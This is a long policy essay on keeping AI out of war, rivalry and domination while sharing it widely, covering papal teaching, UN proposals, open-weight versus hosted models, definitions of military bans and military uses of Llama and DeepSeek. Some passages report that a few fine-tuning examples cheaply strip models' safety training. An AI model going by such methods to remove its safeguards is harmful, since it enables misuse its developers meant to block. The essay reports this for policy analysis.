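# Whether AI can be kept from serving war, economic competition and domination while still being widely distributed

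## What the promise says and why it is hard to keep

In 2026 a pope, an assembly of Nobel laureates and the Secretary-General of the United Nations (UN) each asked that artificial intelligence (AI) not serve war, rivalry or domination, and that everyone share in it. Pope Leo XIV made both requests in paragraph 110 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal letter of papal teaching) that he signed on 15 May 2026. He calls for "disarming" AI, by which he means freeing it from armed competition, including economic and cognitive as well as military competition. He also asks that AI be "welcoming and accessible".

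Keeping AI from serving war, economic competition and domination is in tension with distributing it widely. The obvious way to stop people from doing harm with a tool is to control who gets it, but whoever controls access to AI has a great deal of power.

### What Leo asks, and of whom

Disarming AI, as Leo XIV describes it, involves more than giving up weapons. In *Presentation of the Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), he said that he had deliberately chosen a strong word, and explained it as freeing AI from "logics that turn it into an instrument of domination, exclusion and death". A company that sold nothing to any army, but used its models to drive every competitor out of business, would still fall short of this. Because the list includes exclusion, access to AI is part of what he means by disarming it. He also said that AI, like nuclear energy, must be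 at the service of all.

"Cognitive" competition is the vaguest item. The closest remark in the same speech is a warning that peace is at risk when technology weakens people's critical sense. This suggests the term means contests over what people believe and how well they can judge it, though one sentence is weak evidence for a definition.

Paragraphs 107 to 109 of the encyclical, which lead up to the call for disarmament, discuss who controls AI and make the case for universal access. *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (Clarke, 2026) summarises the encyclical as urging civil society, AI builders and governments not to leave the pivotal decisions to technology elites alone. In practice, governments, armed forces and competing companies would have to disarm, while whoever owns the models and the computers would have to provide access. Those are largely the same few parties.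 According to The Next Web's *UN’s first global AI science panel* (2026), a UN scientific panel estimated that the United States controls about three-quarters of the computing power behind the leading AI supercomputers, and China roughly 15 per cent. Leo said that the Church has no technical answers to offer, so others will have to find the means.

Leo has since used the word more narrowly. In a post of 30 October, reported in *Pope Leo says AI 'must be disarmed' ahead of weapons talks* (Silverman, 2026), he argued that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force need informed human oversight, and that "for this reason" AI must be disarmed. He addressed the post to states about to discuss autonomous weapons (weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action) in Geneva. A government could fully meet this request and still compete economically without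 restraint. But Leo has kept the broad theme too, choosing "Disarming Technology, Serving Peace" as the title for the Church's World Day of Peace on 1 January 2027 (ICN, *60th World Day of Peace theme*). Anyone who signs up to "disarmed" AI should therefore check whether the broad or the narrow meaning is intended.

### The same requests from laureates and the UN

The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), better known as the Rome Declaration, came out of a three-day meeting in July. Its signatories object that a small number of countries and corporations hold a growing share of the most advanced AI, computing resources and data. They want to "disarm the next arms race" through measures including benefit-sharing mechanisms, restraint in the most destabilising applications, a treaty against the reckless integration of AI into nuclear command and launch systems,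 and shared mechanisms for a coordinated slowdown of frontier development.

This text is more cautious than Leo's on both counts. It calls for restraint in some applications, whereas Leo wants AI out of armed competition altogether. Benefit sharing means giving others the gains from AI, such as money, services or discoveries, without giving them the models. The laureates also call for a digital commons, but it would hold data about nuclear weapons, ungoverned AI and similar threats.

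Clarke reports that more than 200 people attended, including experts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, three of the companies that build the most capable models. But the declaration is weak evidence that secular opinion reached Leo's position independently, because the Vatican hosted the meeting and its organisers presented it as an outgrowth of the encyclical, according to Religion Watch's *On/File* (2026).

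António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, is a better witness on that point because he made both requests before the encyclical appeared. In February he told governments in New Delhi that "AI must belong to everyone", asked them to prevent misuse, and proposed a $3 billion fund for skills, data and affordable computing power in developing countries (*Secretary-General's remarks at the AI Impact Summit Opening Ceremony*). At a UN meeting in Geneva in July, he put the previous year's private investment in AI infrastructure at close to half a trillion dollars (*Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*), so the fund would be about 0.6 per cent of that amount.

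The two requests appear together most clearly in a speech he gave in Shanghai eleven days later. In *Secretary-General*, Guterres (2026) asked for "open models countries can adapt" and praised China's open-source strategy as an enormous success. A few paragraphs later, he insisted that humans keep control over every life-and-death decision. He did not say how a country that adapts an open model would be held to this requirement. Both a health ministry and a defence ministry can adapt such a model. Guterres had acknowledged the problem in Geneva, where he said that his forum dealt with civilian AI but that "the same models and chips have moved onto the battlefield."

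Some critics think the UN's programme would deepen the concentration of AI that its own scientists warn about (Tech Policy Press, *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It*). And the United States, one of the governments that matter most, does not share the UN's aim. Guterres and President Trump addressed the General Assembly on the same day in September (Moyo 2026, *UN chief warns about ‘killer robots’ amid AI debate*). Guterres spoke of highly concentrated power and of including developing countries in the benefits. Trump said, "Whoever wins superintelligence wins." By late November, Guterres was describing the result to the Security Council as an uncontrolled race and asking who gets to shape, oversee and benefit from AI (Xinhua 2026, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*).

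### How people share AI models

Whether a promise of this kind can hold depends a good deal on how a model gets from its maker to its users.

A modern AI model consists mostly of numbers, called weights, that are set during training and can be stored in a file. Anyone with that file and powerful enough computers can run the model. The developer of an open-weight model lets anyone download the file. With hosted access, which most commercial chatbots use, the file stays on the owner's computers, and users send requests and receive answers. The owner can then see how people use the model, refuse some requests and close accounts.

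Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on new examples to change how it behaves. Hospitals and translators use it to fit a model to their work. It can also remove safeguards, such as a model's training to refuse to help with weapons. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes an experiment in which Qi and colleagues broke the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a hosted model, with as few as ten hostile examples and for less than 20 cents. They broke those of Llama 2, an open-weight model, in the same way. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites work by Lermen and colleagues, who undid the safety training of the largest Llama 2 chat model for under $200 of computing. These models are old now, but in 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute found that a few dozen examples and a few minutes were still enough to remove safeguards.

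So open weights and hosted access differ in how much control the owner keeps, not in price. The owner of a hosted model can screen the training examples, withdraw the altered model and bar the customer, but nobody can recall a published file. Developers still have some defence before release, because fine-tuning that removes refusals does not by itself give a model knowledge it lacks. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), OpenAI deliberately fine-tuned its own open-weight gpt-oss models for harm and reported that they stayed below its thresholds for high capability.

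AI is also a dual-use technology, meaning it serves both civilian and military ends. This matters more for AI than for something like a missile guidance chip, because the civilian and military products can be the same file. A model that finds software flaws so that a bank can repair them can also find them for an attacker.

The last term, credible commitment, comes from the study of bargaining. It means a promise that others believe because whoever made it cannot break it or would lose too much by doing so. Publishing a model's weights is a credible commitment to access because the developer cannot take the model back, even if a later chief executive or government wants to. It also makes any promise about how people will use the model nearly worthless. With hosted access, the owner can credibly promise to stop certain customers because it has the means to do so, but its promise to keep serving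 everybody fairly rests on little besides its word unless a law or contract backs it.

### The conflict between restriction and access

Suppose a developer promises that nobody will use its model to choose bombing targets. The promise is empty unless somebody can notice that use and stop it. Whoever runs a general-purpose model is best placed to do this, so the developer keeps the weights and decides who may use the model and for what.

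An owner who can cut off a weapons laboratory can use the same switch to cut off a newspaper, a competitor or a whole country. Domination, in the sense that fits these promises, is having the power to interfere with others at will, without their being able to check it, whether or not the holder uses that power. So if an unchecked gatekeeper enforces the ban on war and rivalry, the arrangement breaks the ban on domination, even if the gatekeeper is scrupulous.

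The developer could publish the weights and so give up its power to cut anyone off, including the weapons laboratory. Restricting use seems to require a gatekeeper with power over everyone else.

In cybersecurity, for example, heavily restricting AI tools that find software flaws would cut misuse significantly, as *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) argues, but it would also leave small firms and poorly funded defenders exposed while rich organisations protect themselves with AI. The developer also doesn't always decide who gets access. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) gives the case of Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong security skills. Anthropic wanted to let more companies use it, and the US government opposed the plan.

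Researchers have not settled how to weigh the dangers of concentrating access to AI against those of distributing it widely. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), which compares the literatures on AI safety and AI ethics, finds that the main disagreement over open models is how much centralised control is justified, and that technical answers are still missing. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) concludes that "neither pattern is automatically safe" and that the outcome depends on accountability and on whether people can contest decisions.

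The conflict is a little less sharp in practice than on paper. Unless open releases stop, a gatekeeper can withhold a given ability only for a limited time. *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the best open-weight models about a year behind the best closed ones, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the lag at only several months. Open weights also don't eliminate gatekeepers, because a country that downloads a large model still depends on whoever sells the chips and electricity needed to run it. This is presumably why Guterres asks for affordable computing power as well as open models.

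### Possible ways out

The conflict follows only if several assumptions hold together, and proposals for escaping it mostly work by giving one of them up.

One assumption is that the ban has to be as broad as paragraph 110. Negotiators could settle for narrower prohibitions, such as a ban on weapons that pick human targets on their own, or on AI that can launch nuclear missiles. An army can obey such rules whatever models it has, so they may not require restricting access to models. But the promise would then not cover economic rivalry or most military uses.

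A developer could give partial access to AI by releasing some models or abilities and holding back others. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* proposes tiers of open-weight release that depend on demonstrated safety and on the risk in context, and *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* would match access and capability limits to the user. The laureates' benefit sharing goes furthest, because the recipients get no model.

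The argument also depends on the assumption that the supplier must do the enforcing. Rules could instead apply to users, just as fraud laws apply to someone who commits fraud by telephone rather than to the telephone's maker. Models could then be distributed freely, and a state or company that used one for a forbidden purpose would be held responsible afterwards. Such rules require verification, which means checking that another party is keeping an agreement, and someone able to punish a powerful offender.

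Finally, several parties could share control over access to AI, rather than leaving it to a single company or government that answers to nobody. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* mentions a transnational oversight committee modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked body that inspects civilian nuclear sites, and Guterres wants a multilateral framework with independent oversight. These parties would still have the power to refuse access, but the people affected would have some means of checking it.

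## Stating what is forbidden: war, rivalry and domination

A promise to keep AI out of war, rivalry and domination is only useful if outsiders can tell when a signatory breaks it. None of the three words is precise enough for that. An air force's payroll software serves war in some sense, and a bakery that uses a chatbot to write better advertisements is competing.

### Four bans on military use

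A signatory could promise to prevent, from the widest ban to the narrowest:

1. any military use, including payroll, medicine and transport;
2. any weapons use, meaning use in a weapon or in choosing and striking targets;
3. lethal decisions without human control;
4. unlawful use, meaning use that breaks the existing law of armed conflict.

The narrower bans don't always fall entirely within the broader ones. A strike can be unlawful even if a human carefully approved it, and a weapon acting alone can hit a lawful target. The ban on unlawful use is the narrowest in the sense that it forbids only what is already illegal.

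Iran's government has asked for the widest ban. Its UN ambassador told the Security Council in November that technology should serve "exclusively peaceful purposes" (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). Two months earlier, Anthropic had disclosed that an Iran-linked actor used its Claude model to try to target US naval forces (CBS News, *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military*). "Iran-linked" leaves open whether the government was behind the attempt.

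Access Now's *Joint statement on AI in warfare*, which Amnesty International and more than 130 other organisations signed, goes nearly as far. The signatories want companies to stop supplying AI for the kill chain, the military's name for the sequence of finding, choosing and striking a target. They also want companies to withhold AI that supports non-lethal military decisions until armed forces can show genuine accountability and human control. They would presumably still allow uses such as payroll.

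A ban on all military use would also stop uses that protect people. During the US campaign against Iran, AI cut the time needed to send threat intelligence to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds, according to an Air Force general cited in The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. Supporters of the ban could reply that those aircraft were part of a bombing campaign. Logistics isn't clearly harmless either. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes AI tools for resupplying Army artillery units with ammunition and for planning daily air sorties, which now takes 72 hours. These are proposals, not documented uses, but supplying artillery with shells faster would contribute to killing about as directly as much intelligence work does.

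### Where targeting software belongs

The Iran war shows why "weapons use" needs a definition. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 within 38 days. According to The Washington Institute, Palantir's Maven Smart System combined intelligence from many sources to identify and rank targets, with Claude as an additional reasoning layer inside it. CSET reports that 20 people in an Army corps had earlier used Maven to do targeting work that took 2,000 people in 2003.

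A ban on using AI for weapons should name target selection in its text. If "weapon" means only a missile or a drone, a company whose model helps Maven rank thousands of targets could truthfully say that it supplies no AI for weapons. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software able to select targets and direct force should itself count as an autonomous weapon. CSIS, a Washington think tank, wants the United States to build more of this software, so the argument can't be put down to a wish for disarmament.

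Israel's Gospel and Lavender systems, which recommended targets in Gaza, would then clearly fall under it. Access Now and its co-signatories say such systems dilute human responsibility and may help conceal international crimes. Whether the systems also break a ban on lethal decisions without human control depends on what the humans did.

### How much human control is enough

CSIS explains that US policy decides whether a weapon is autonomous by what its operator still has to do after switching it on, not by its hardware. DefenseScoop reported that Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the Iran campaign, said "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it* reports that other commanders distinguish between AI that supports the kill chain and AI that controls it. By their account, none of the 13,000 strikes broke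 this ban.

But a person who has a few seconds to approve a target may add very little. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that operators get very little time to review the intelligence. In 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 quoted an intelligence officer who spent about 20 seconds on each Lavender target. The Israeli army replied that Lavender is only a database for cross-checking intelligence and that analysts examine each target independently. Without records of those reviews, an outsider can't tell who is right.

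Real human control doesn't make the choice good, either. In May, the Los Angeles Times reported that Israeli AI-powered systems had tracked a 62-year-old man in Lebanon, a former Hezbollah fighter who by then had an administrative role rebuilding a village. Human operators oversaw the drone strike that killed him outside his family home, according to Task & Purpose (2026).

In Ukraine, AI usually takes over at the end of a drone's attack. A reporter for NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) watched a test of the Lupynis, a drone that dozens of Ukrainian units use. The pilot steered it by hand and chose a target, an old car driving along a dirt road. The drone locked on, the pilot let go of the stick, and an onboard computer flew it to the target. The computer can handle the last 500 metres, which matters because jamming often cuts the radio link near the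 front. AI-guided drones were still rare in 2024, when Kyiv contracted for nearly two million drones and only about 10,000 definitely had AI guidance, according to Breaking Defense (2025).

Because a person picks the target, the Lupynis passes a ban on lethal decisions without human control. Whether anything in Ukraine fails it is surprisingly hard to establish:

- Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) gives Ukraine as an example of a battlefield where autonomous weapons are now being deployed.
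- The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*, citing CSIS, reports that no system there finds, selects and engages targets by itself.
- CSIS is inconsistent about Russia. *Defining Autonomy* has a passage denying that anyone has fielded full autonomy on a drone and a later one stating that Russia is already fielding it.
- Small Wars Journal (2026) relays a claim by a Ukrainian drone developer that drones in one test had full authority to select and kill. Kyiv hasn't confirmed it. The same article describes a Ukrainian prohibition on AI in the final stage of interception, which is hard to square with the Lupynis.

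This disagreement is partly about facts and partly about words. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) writes that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, which leaves a gap at the centre of US policy. One existing gun system that shoots down rockets and mortar shells could fit several of the Pentagon's definitions, depending on the mode its crew selects (Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive*).

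The US directive does not ban any type of weapon either. As Lawfare explains, it only sets out which systems need an extra review before development. In June a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, and by December the Pentagon was setting near-term deadlines for a new Autonomous Warfare Command (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

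Stop Killer Robots also wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. Such a ban could be easier to check than a requirement for "meaningful human control", because an inspector can look at what a system has learned to recognise. The Lupynis team lists vehicles, tanks and flying objects. But tanks have people inside them, and a software update could add people to the list overnight.

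### What a ban on unlawful use leaves out

The law of armed conflict requires armies to distinguish civilians from fighters, to avoid civilian harm that is excessive for the military gain, and to take precautions. An all-lawful-use clause in a contract lets a government buyer use a model for anything the law allows, so it adds no limits beyond these. Anthropic's refusal to accept such a clause led to its dispute with the Pentagon.

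On the first day of the Iran war, a strike hit an all-girls elementary school in Minab and killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. According to O'Connor, US officials have told several news outlets that US forces were involved, and the reports attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Whether the strike was unlawful depends on what commanders knew and which precautions they took. Nine months after the strike, the Pentagon has not released its findings, and outsiders who have to wait for the attacker's own inquiry cannot check independently whether the strike was lawful.

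*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence that early use of Maven in Somalia reduced harm, and civilian harm rose when the technology arrived. Those early experiments are a poor guide to the software of 2026, but the burden of proof is on those who expect AI to make armies more precise, and so more lawful, as people who are content with this ban often do. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that armed forces don't get civilian-protection features in AI tools because they rarely ask for them.

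| Use | Any military use | Any weapons use | Lethal decisions without human control | Unlawful use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat warnings to cockpits (Iran) | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Planning ammunition resupply (proposed) | Forbidden | Unclear | Allowed | Allowed |
| Recommending targets (Iran, Gaza) | Forbidden | Forbidden if the text names target selection | Depends on the review | Depends on the strike |
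| Drone flying itself to a target a pilot chose (Ukraine) | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed | Depends on the strike |
| Drone choosing and killing by itself (Ukraine, unconfirmed) | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Depends on the strike |

### One model under each ban

An AI model can label objects in satellite images, such as ships, trucks, flooded roads and buildings. Aid agencies can use it after an earthquake, and an army can use the same file, with the same labels, to find missile launchers.

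A ban on any military use forbids the army to use the model, even to plan flood relief. The supplier of a hosted model can check compliance fairly well by looking at who its customers are, although a contractor or a civilian mapping agency might pass the model's output on to the army. If the model is open-weight, nobody can check who runs it.

A ban on weapons use would let the army count trucks at a border but not add one of those trucks to a target list. The supplier sees the same request either way, because whether the use is allowed depends on where the army's own systems send the label next. Stanley (2026), in testimony to the US House Armed Services Committee, said that the best computer vision models "mean nothing inside a broken workflow", and credited Maven's success to software built around how people make decisions. So an inspector would learn much more from the software around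 the labelling model than from the model itself.

If the only ban is on lethal decisions without human control, the army may use the model for targeting as long as an analyst confirms that the object is a launcher before anyone fires. It may not let the model's "launcher" label trigger a weapon directly. To check this, an inspector would need the army's logs, including what each analyst looked at and for how long.

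A ban on unlawful use alone might allow even the direct connection. Suppose the model correctly labels a building in an old image as a barracks, but the building has since become a school, and the army strikes it. Whether the strike was lawful depends on whether someone should have obtained a newer image, and only people with access to the army's files can answer that.

### The moral dispute over military AI

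Leo XIV devotes much of the fifth chapter of *Magnifica Humanitas* to war, and warns at length against entrusting lethal decisions to AI. He also calls just war theory "outdated" and says people have too often used it to justify any kind of war. The theory sets conditions for going to war, such as a just cause and the exhaustion of other means, and rules for how to fight. Catholics have used it since at least the fifth century, according to Daily Sabah's *Pope Leo declares ‘just war’ theory outdated in Vatican document* (2026).

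Readers disagree about how far Pope Leo goes in questioning just war theory. Catholic News Service's *Encyclical* says he questions whether the theory remains valid in modern warfare, while National Catholic Register's *Can Wars Still Be Just?* reads him as asking for a re-examination of the whole theory, including legitimate self-defence. The theologian Anna Rowlands says that he "doesn't completely repudiate" the theory but questions its "moral performance", meaning how easily it justifies conflict in practice (*In AI encyclical, Pope Leo moves church’s needle on slavery, just war*). She adds that impersonal conflict and faster decisions put more pressure on the theory.

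Defenders of just war theory can admit that it is abused and still object to dropping it. Someone who thinks a war is unjust needs a standard for judging it, and the theory provides one. The rules about civilians in the law of armed conflict also grew partly out of the same tradition, so a promise that bans unlawful use relies on that tradition even if the signatories don't realize it.

US Vice President JD Vance shows that a government can agree with Leo about delegating military decisions to AI while fighting a war that Leo condemns. Crux's *Leo in new AI text condemns culture of power that fuels war* (2026) reports that Vance has repeatedly invoked just war theory to defend the Iran war. Yet he cited the encyclical when he told Air Force graduates that military personnel must have the final say on targets, according to Defense Daily's *Military Personnel Must Retain Targeting Decision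 Go Or No Go, Vance Says*.

Invaded states have the best case against the wider bans. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company makes the Lupynis, sold pet cameras until Russia's full-scale invasion led him to turn to weapons. He told NPR that AI gives an advantage to a side facing a far more capable enemy. CSIS estimates that a typical strike with one small drone takes three to six people, and Ukraine has fewer people than Russia. If Ukraine gave up all weapons uses of AI and Russia didn't, the ban would help the invader. *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, a headline in the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media, suggests how odd the demand looks from Kyiv.

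This argument is much weaker against a ban on lethal decisions without human control, since Ukraine's best-documented AI drones already comply with such a ban. That could change if jamming gets worse, or if Russia's drones gain a lot from choosing their own targets. The argument is also open to abuse, because nearly every government describes its wars as defensive. Compliance with a ban that applies to both sides can be checked without first settling who started the war.

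Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, extends the case from invaded states to democracies in general. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he proposes that a coalition of democracies build powerful AI first, slow its adversaries by denying them chips, and use AI to achieve military superiority. The coalition would offer other countries a share of the benefits in return for their support. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he adds that democracies should use AI for defence in all ways except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. He rules out domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda, and is wary of fully autonomous weapons but does not rule them out.

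Restraint by democracies alone won't keep AI out of war if autocracies are going to arm themselves with it regardless. But Amodei's plan requires trust that democracies will use their superiority well, and a democracy fought the Iran war with his own model in its targeting software. People who think that war was just will take this as support for him, while those who side with Leo will see exactly the misuse Leo describes. The plan also makes access a reward for allies, which is far from making AI welcoming to everyone.

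### Three kinds of economic rivalry

Leo wants AI freed from economic competition as well, and here the word covers at least three different things.

In ordinary market competition, companies try to win customers with better or cheaper products, which generally helps AI become widely available. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that the cost of using a model about as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Better chips and methods account for part of that, but a monopolist would have had less reason to pass the savings on. An agreement among AI companies to stop competing on price would also be an illegal cartel in the United States and the European Union. Keeping a promise of "no economic competition" would therefore make access more expensive and might break the law.

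A race is competition in which each side moves faster or takes more risk for fear that the other will win. The complaint against rivalry is much stronger for races, because they may harm people who never agreed to the risk. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its safety framework so that it could adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would do so only if the change didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, but such a clause still makes one company's caution depend on another's.

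Market competition is easier to tell apart from a race by a company's conduct than by its motive, because the same pressure leads companies to lower prices and to shorten tests. An outsider can check whether a company released a model before finishing the safety tests it had announced, and whether it dropped a safeguard after a rival's launch.

The European Union's 2023 law on economic coercion applies when a country restricts trade or investment, or threatens to, in order to make the EU or a member state change a particular policy. US controls on selling advanced chips to China are a doubtful case under that definition, because their stated aim is to deny China a capability, not to extract a concession. China's 2025 controls on rare earths, the metals that chipmakers and many other manufacturers need, fit the definition better. Beijing cited national security, but it suspended the broadest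 of them as part of a trade truce with Washington. Outsiders can look for a demand attached to a restriction, although governments don't always state their demands in public.

### Domination and the kind monopolist

The philosopher Philip Pettit gives the most useful account of domination for this purpose. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argues that a person is dominated, and so unfree, when someone else has the power to interfere with them at will, even if that power is never used. His example is the slave of a kindly master. The master never interferes, but he could at any moment, and the slave has to live with that, perhaps by flattering him and avoiding anything that might annoy him. Many people think of freedom as the absence of interference, and Thomas Hobbes held a view of this kind, but by that definition the slave would be free.

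Pettit therefore defines freedom as non-domination. One party dominates another to the extent that it can arbitrarily interfere in choices the other is in a position to make. In later work he explains "arbitrary" as uncontrolled by the person who suffers the interference. A tax that citizens can contest and vote out interferes with them but isn't domination on this view, because they have control over it. The kindly master dominates even if he never interferes, because he has the power to do so and those under him can't control how he uses it.

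Suppose that one company owns the only highly capable model. It charges very little, serves every country, and has never refused anyone unfairly. Its users are still like the kindly master's slave in one respect, which is that they could do nothing if the company raised the price, cut off a newspaper or changed what the model will discuss. A journalist who depends on the model already has a reason to go easy on the company. Replacing the owner with a better person wouldn't solve the problem, because there would still be no check on the owner's power.

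Even a friendly supplier can cut off access. In March 2025 the satellite company Maxar confirmed that the US government had temporarily suspended Ukraine's access to a US programme for commercial satellite images. Ukraine had no say over whether it would keep receiving them.

The same reasoning applies to Amodei's coalition of democracies if it gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on all rivals and keep doing so. The coalition would then dominate everyone outside it, even if it shared the benefits generously, unless outsiders had some way to check its power.

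Critics of Pettit, including Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, think freedom depends on how probable interference is, not on whether it is possible. They would say that if the company is almost certain never to cut anyone off, its users lose very little freedom. Thomas Simpson objects that some large enough group of people could always band together and interfere with anyone, so a strict version of Pettit's view would imply that everybody is dominated all the time. Both objections are serious, but they are less damaging to a promise about AI, because a few identifiable owners hold the power and the promise has to last for decades, through changes of management and government that nobody can predict.

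Outsiders can also apply Pettit's account without judging the owner's character. They can check whether a customer who loses access can appeal to someone the owner doesn't control, and whether the customer can move to another supplier at a bearable cost.

### Choosing a wording that someone can check

Narrower bans on military use are mostly harder to check than broad ones. A supplier can often find out whether its customer is an army, but it will struggle to find out how carefully an officer reviewed a target, and it will almost never learn whether a commander took every precaution the law requires. Governments accept narrower bans more readily because they restrict governments less, and probably also because the bans are hard to check.

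Narrowing the promise does help with rivalry and domination, because a promise simply not to compete or dominate is too broad for anyone to check. People can check a promise to finish published tests before each release, or to give every customer notice and an independent appeal.

A rule can be checked if it depends on a record or a visible fact rather than on somebody's purpose. For example, "meaningful human control" could be written as a rule that a named officer must approve each target after viewing an image less than a set number of hours old, and that the army must keep a log of these approvals for inspectors. Such a rule might have exposed the outdated intelligence reported at Minab. It would not stop an officer from viewing every image and approving every target, and it does not address whether a war should have been started.

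Drafters can put the broad aim in a preamble and the checkable rules in the body, as many treaties do. They then need to state plainly that only the rules are binding. Otherwise, a company can advertise its AI as disarmed just because it keeps complete logs.

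## Deciding what to share and how much control to keep

A rule that relies on records is useful only if someone has them, which depends largely on what the supplier of an AI system has shared. A supplier can share a model's weights, hosted access to the model, computing power for training or running models, or the benefits of AI without any of the technology.

Suppose a government wants AI for its rural clinics, and its army would like to use whatever the supplier provides. The supplier has promised that nothing it shares will serve war. The table shows what the supplier could still do about the army's use under each form of sharing. Selling chips and renting them out have separate rows because the supplier keeps much more control over chips it rents out.

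| What the supplier shares | What the recipient can do | What the supplier can still see | What the supplier can refuse or withdraw | Can the supplier enforce a ban on military use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Run, copy, alter and pass on the model, even offline | Nothing, unless users publish their work | Future models only | No |
| Hosted access | Send requests and sometimes fine-tune the model | Accounts, requests and answers | Any request or account | Partly: it can bar a known army, but can't follow the answers |
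| Chips, sold | Train or run any model | The buyer, and little after delivery | Future chips, repairs and software | Weakly, by checking buyers |
| Chips, rented | Train or run any model, within the amount rented | The customer and how much it uses, but often not what for | The whole service | Partly, if it knows who the real customer is |
| Benefits | Use the money, service or discovery | How the recipient spends money, if it opens its books | Future payments and services | Mostly, though money saved on clinics can go to the army |

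### What happens after a download

With open weights, the clinics' technicians copy the model onto their own servers and fine-tune it on the local language and patient notes. The notes never leave the country, and no foreign company can switch the system off. The army copies the same model onto its own network and fine-tunes it on field manuals and intelligence reports. The developer doesn't find out about either use, and it can't withhold its next model from the army without withholding it from everyone else. Anyone who has downloaded a model can also remove its safeguards.

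Developers can ban military use in a model's licence, as Meta did for Llama, but that ban did not stop Chinese military researchers. *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024) describes a paper by six researchers from three institutions, two of them under the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of China's People's Liberation Army (PLA). The researchers fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model into ChatBIT, a tool for processing intelligence and answering questions from military decision-makers. They planned to extend it to strategic planning, simulation training and command decisions. Meta replied that any use by the PLA was unauthorised, but it had few ways to enforce its terms. The case became public because the researchers published a paper, which a more secretive army would not do.

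ChatBIT is good evidence that a licence doesn't stop an army from using a model, but poor evidence that Llama helped the PLA much. The team used only 100,000 military dialogue records, which a Meta vice-president called "a drop in the ocean". Meta had an interest in playing this down, but Pomfret and Pang couldn't confirm what ChatBIT could do, and the team hadn't said whether anyone was using it. In a separate paper, two researchers at a state-owned aircraft maker described using Llama 2 to train strategies for electronic jamming from aircraft.

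There is much more evidence about DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its weights. Reuters found signs of DeepSeek models in a dozen PLA tenders from 2025, and of Alibaba's Qwen in one. In February 2025, the state arms maker Norinco unveiled a DeepSeek-powered vehicle that can provide combat support on its own at 50 kilometres per hour. Reuters couldn't verify a claim by researchers at Xi'an Technological University that their DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a task they said would take human planners 48 hours.

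McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* draws on thousands of AI-related PLA procurement documents from the previous three years. One unit asked for a DeepSeek-based system to control a group of unmanned vehicles. Another wanted a cyber training range that would connect to DeepSeek and offer "intelligent attack". A third request concerned propaganda and "psychological attack". Tenders show what the PLA wanted to buy, but McFaul and Bresnick say they can't establish how widely it has adopted such systems. Still, the PLA probably wouldn't have issued hundreds of pages of these requests unless at least some officers found the models useful.

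The US State Department says DeepSeek has willingly helped China's military. DeepSeek did not respond to Reuters' questions. Whether the claim is true hardly matters for a promise about weights, because the military could have downloaded the models without DeepSeek's help.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

If nobody can control a model after its release, its developer could try to keep knowledge that is too dangerous out of it beforehand. Developers add most safeguards after training a model on a huge collection of text, so the dangerous knowledge stays in the weights. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) instead removed the relevant text before training, using biological weapons as their test case.

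They compiled a list of key terms from about 24,000 documents on risky biology, then flagged every training document that contained at least two of them, about 8 per cent of the main collection. The stricter version of the experiment removed every flagged document. In the milder version, a small AI classifier reviewed the flagged documents for the last stage of training and restored the harmless ones. Filtering used less than 1 per cent as much computation as training. The team then trained several models from scratch, with and without the filters. Each had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

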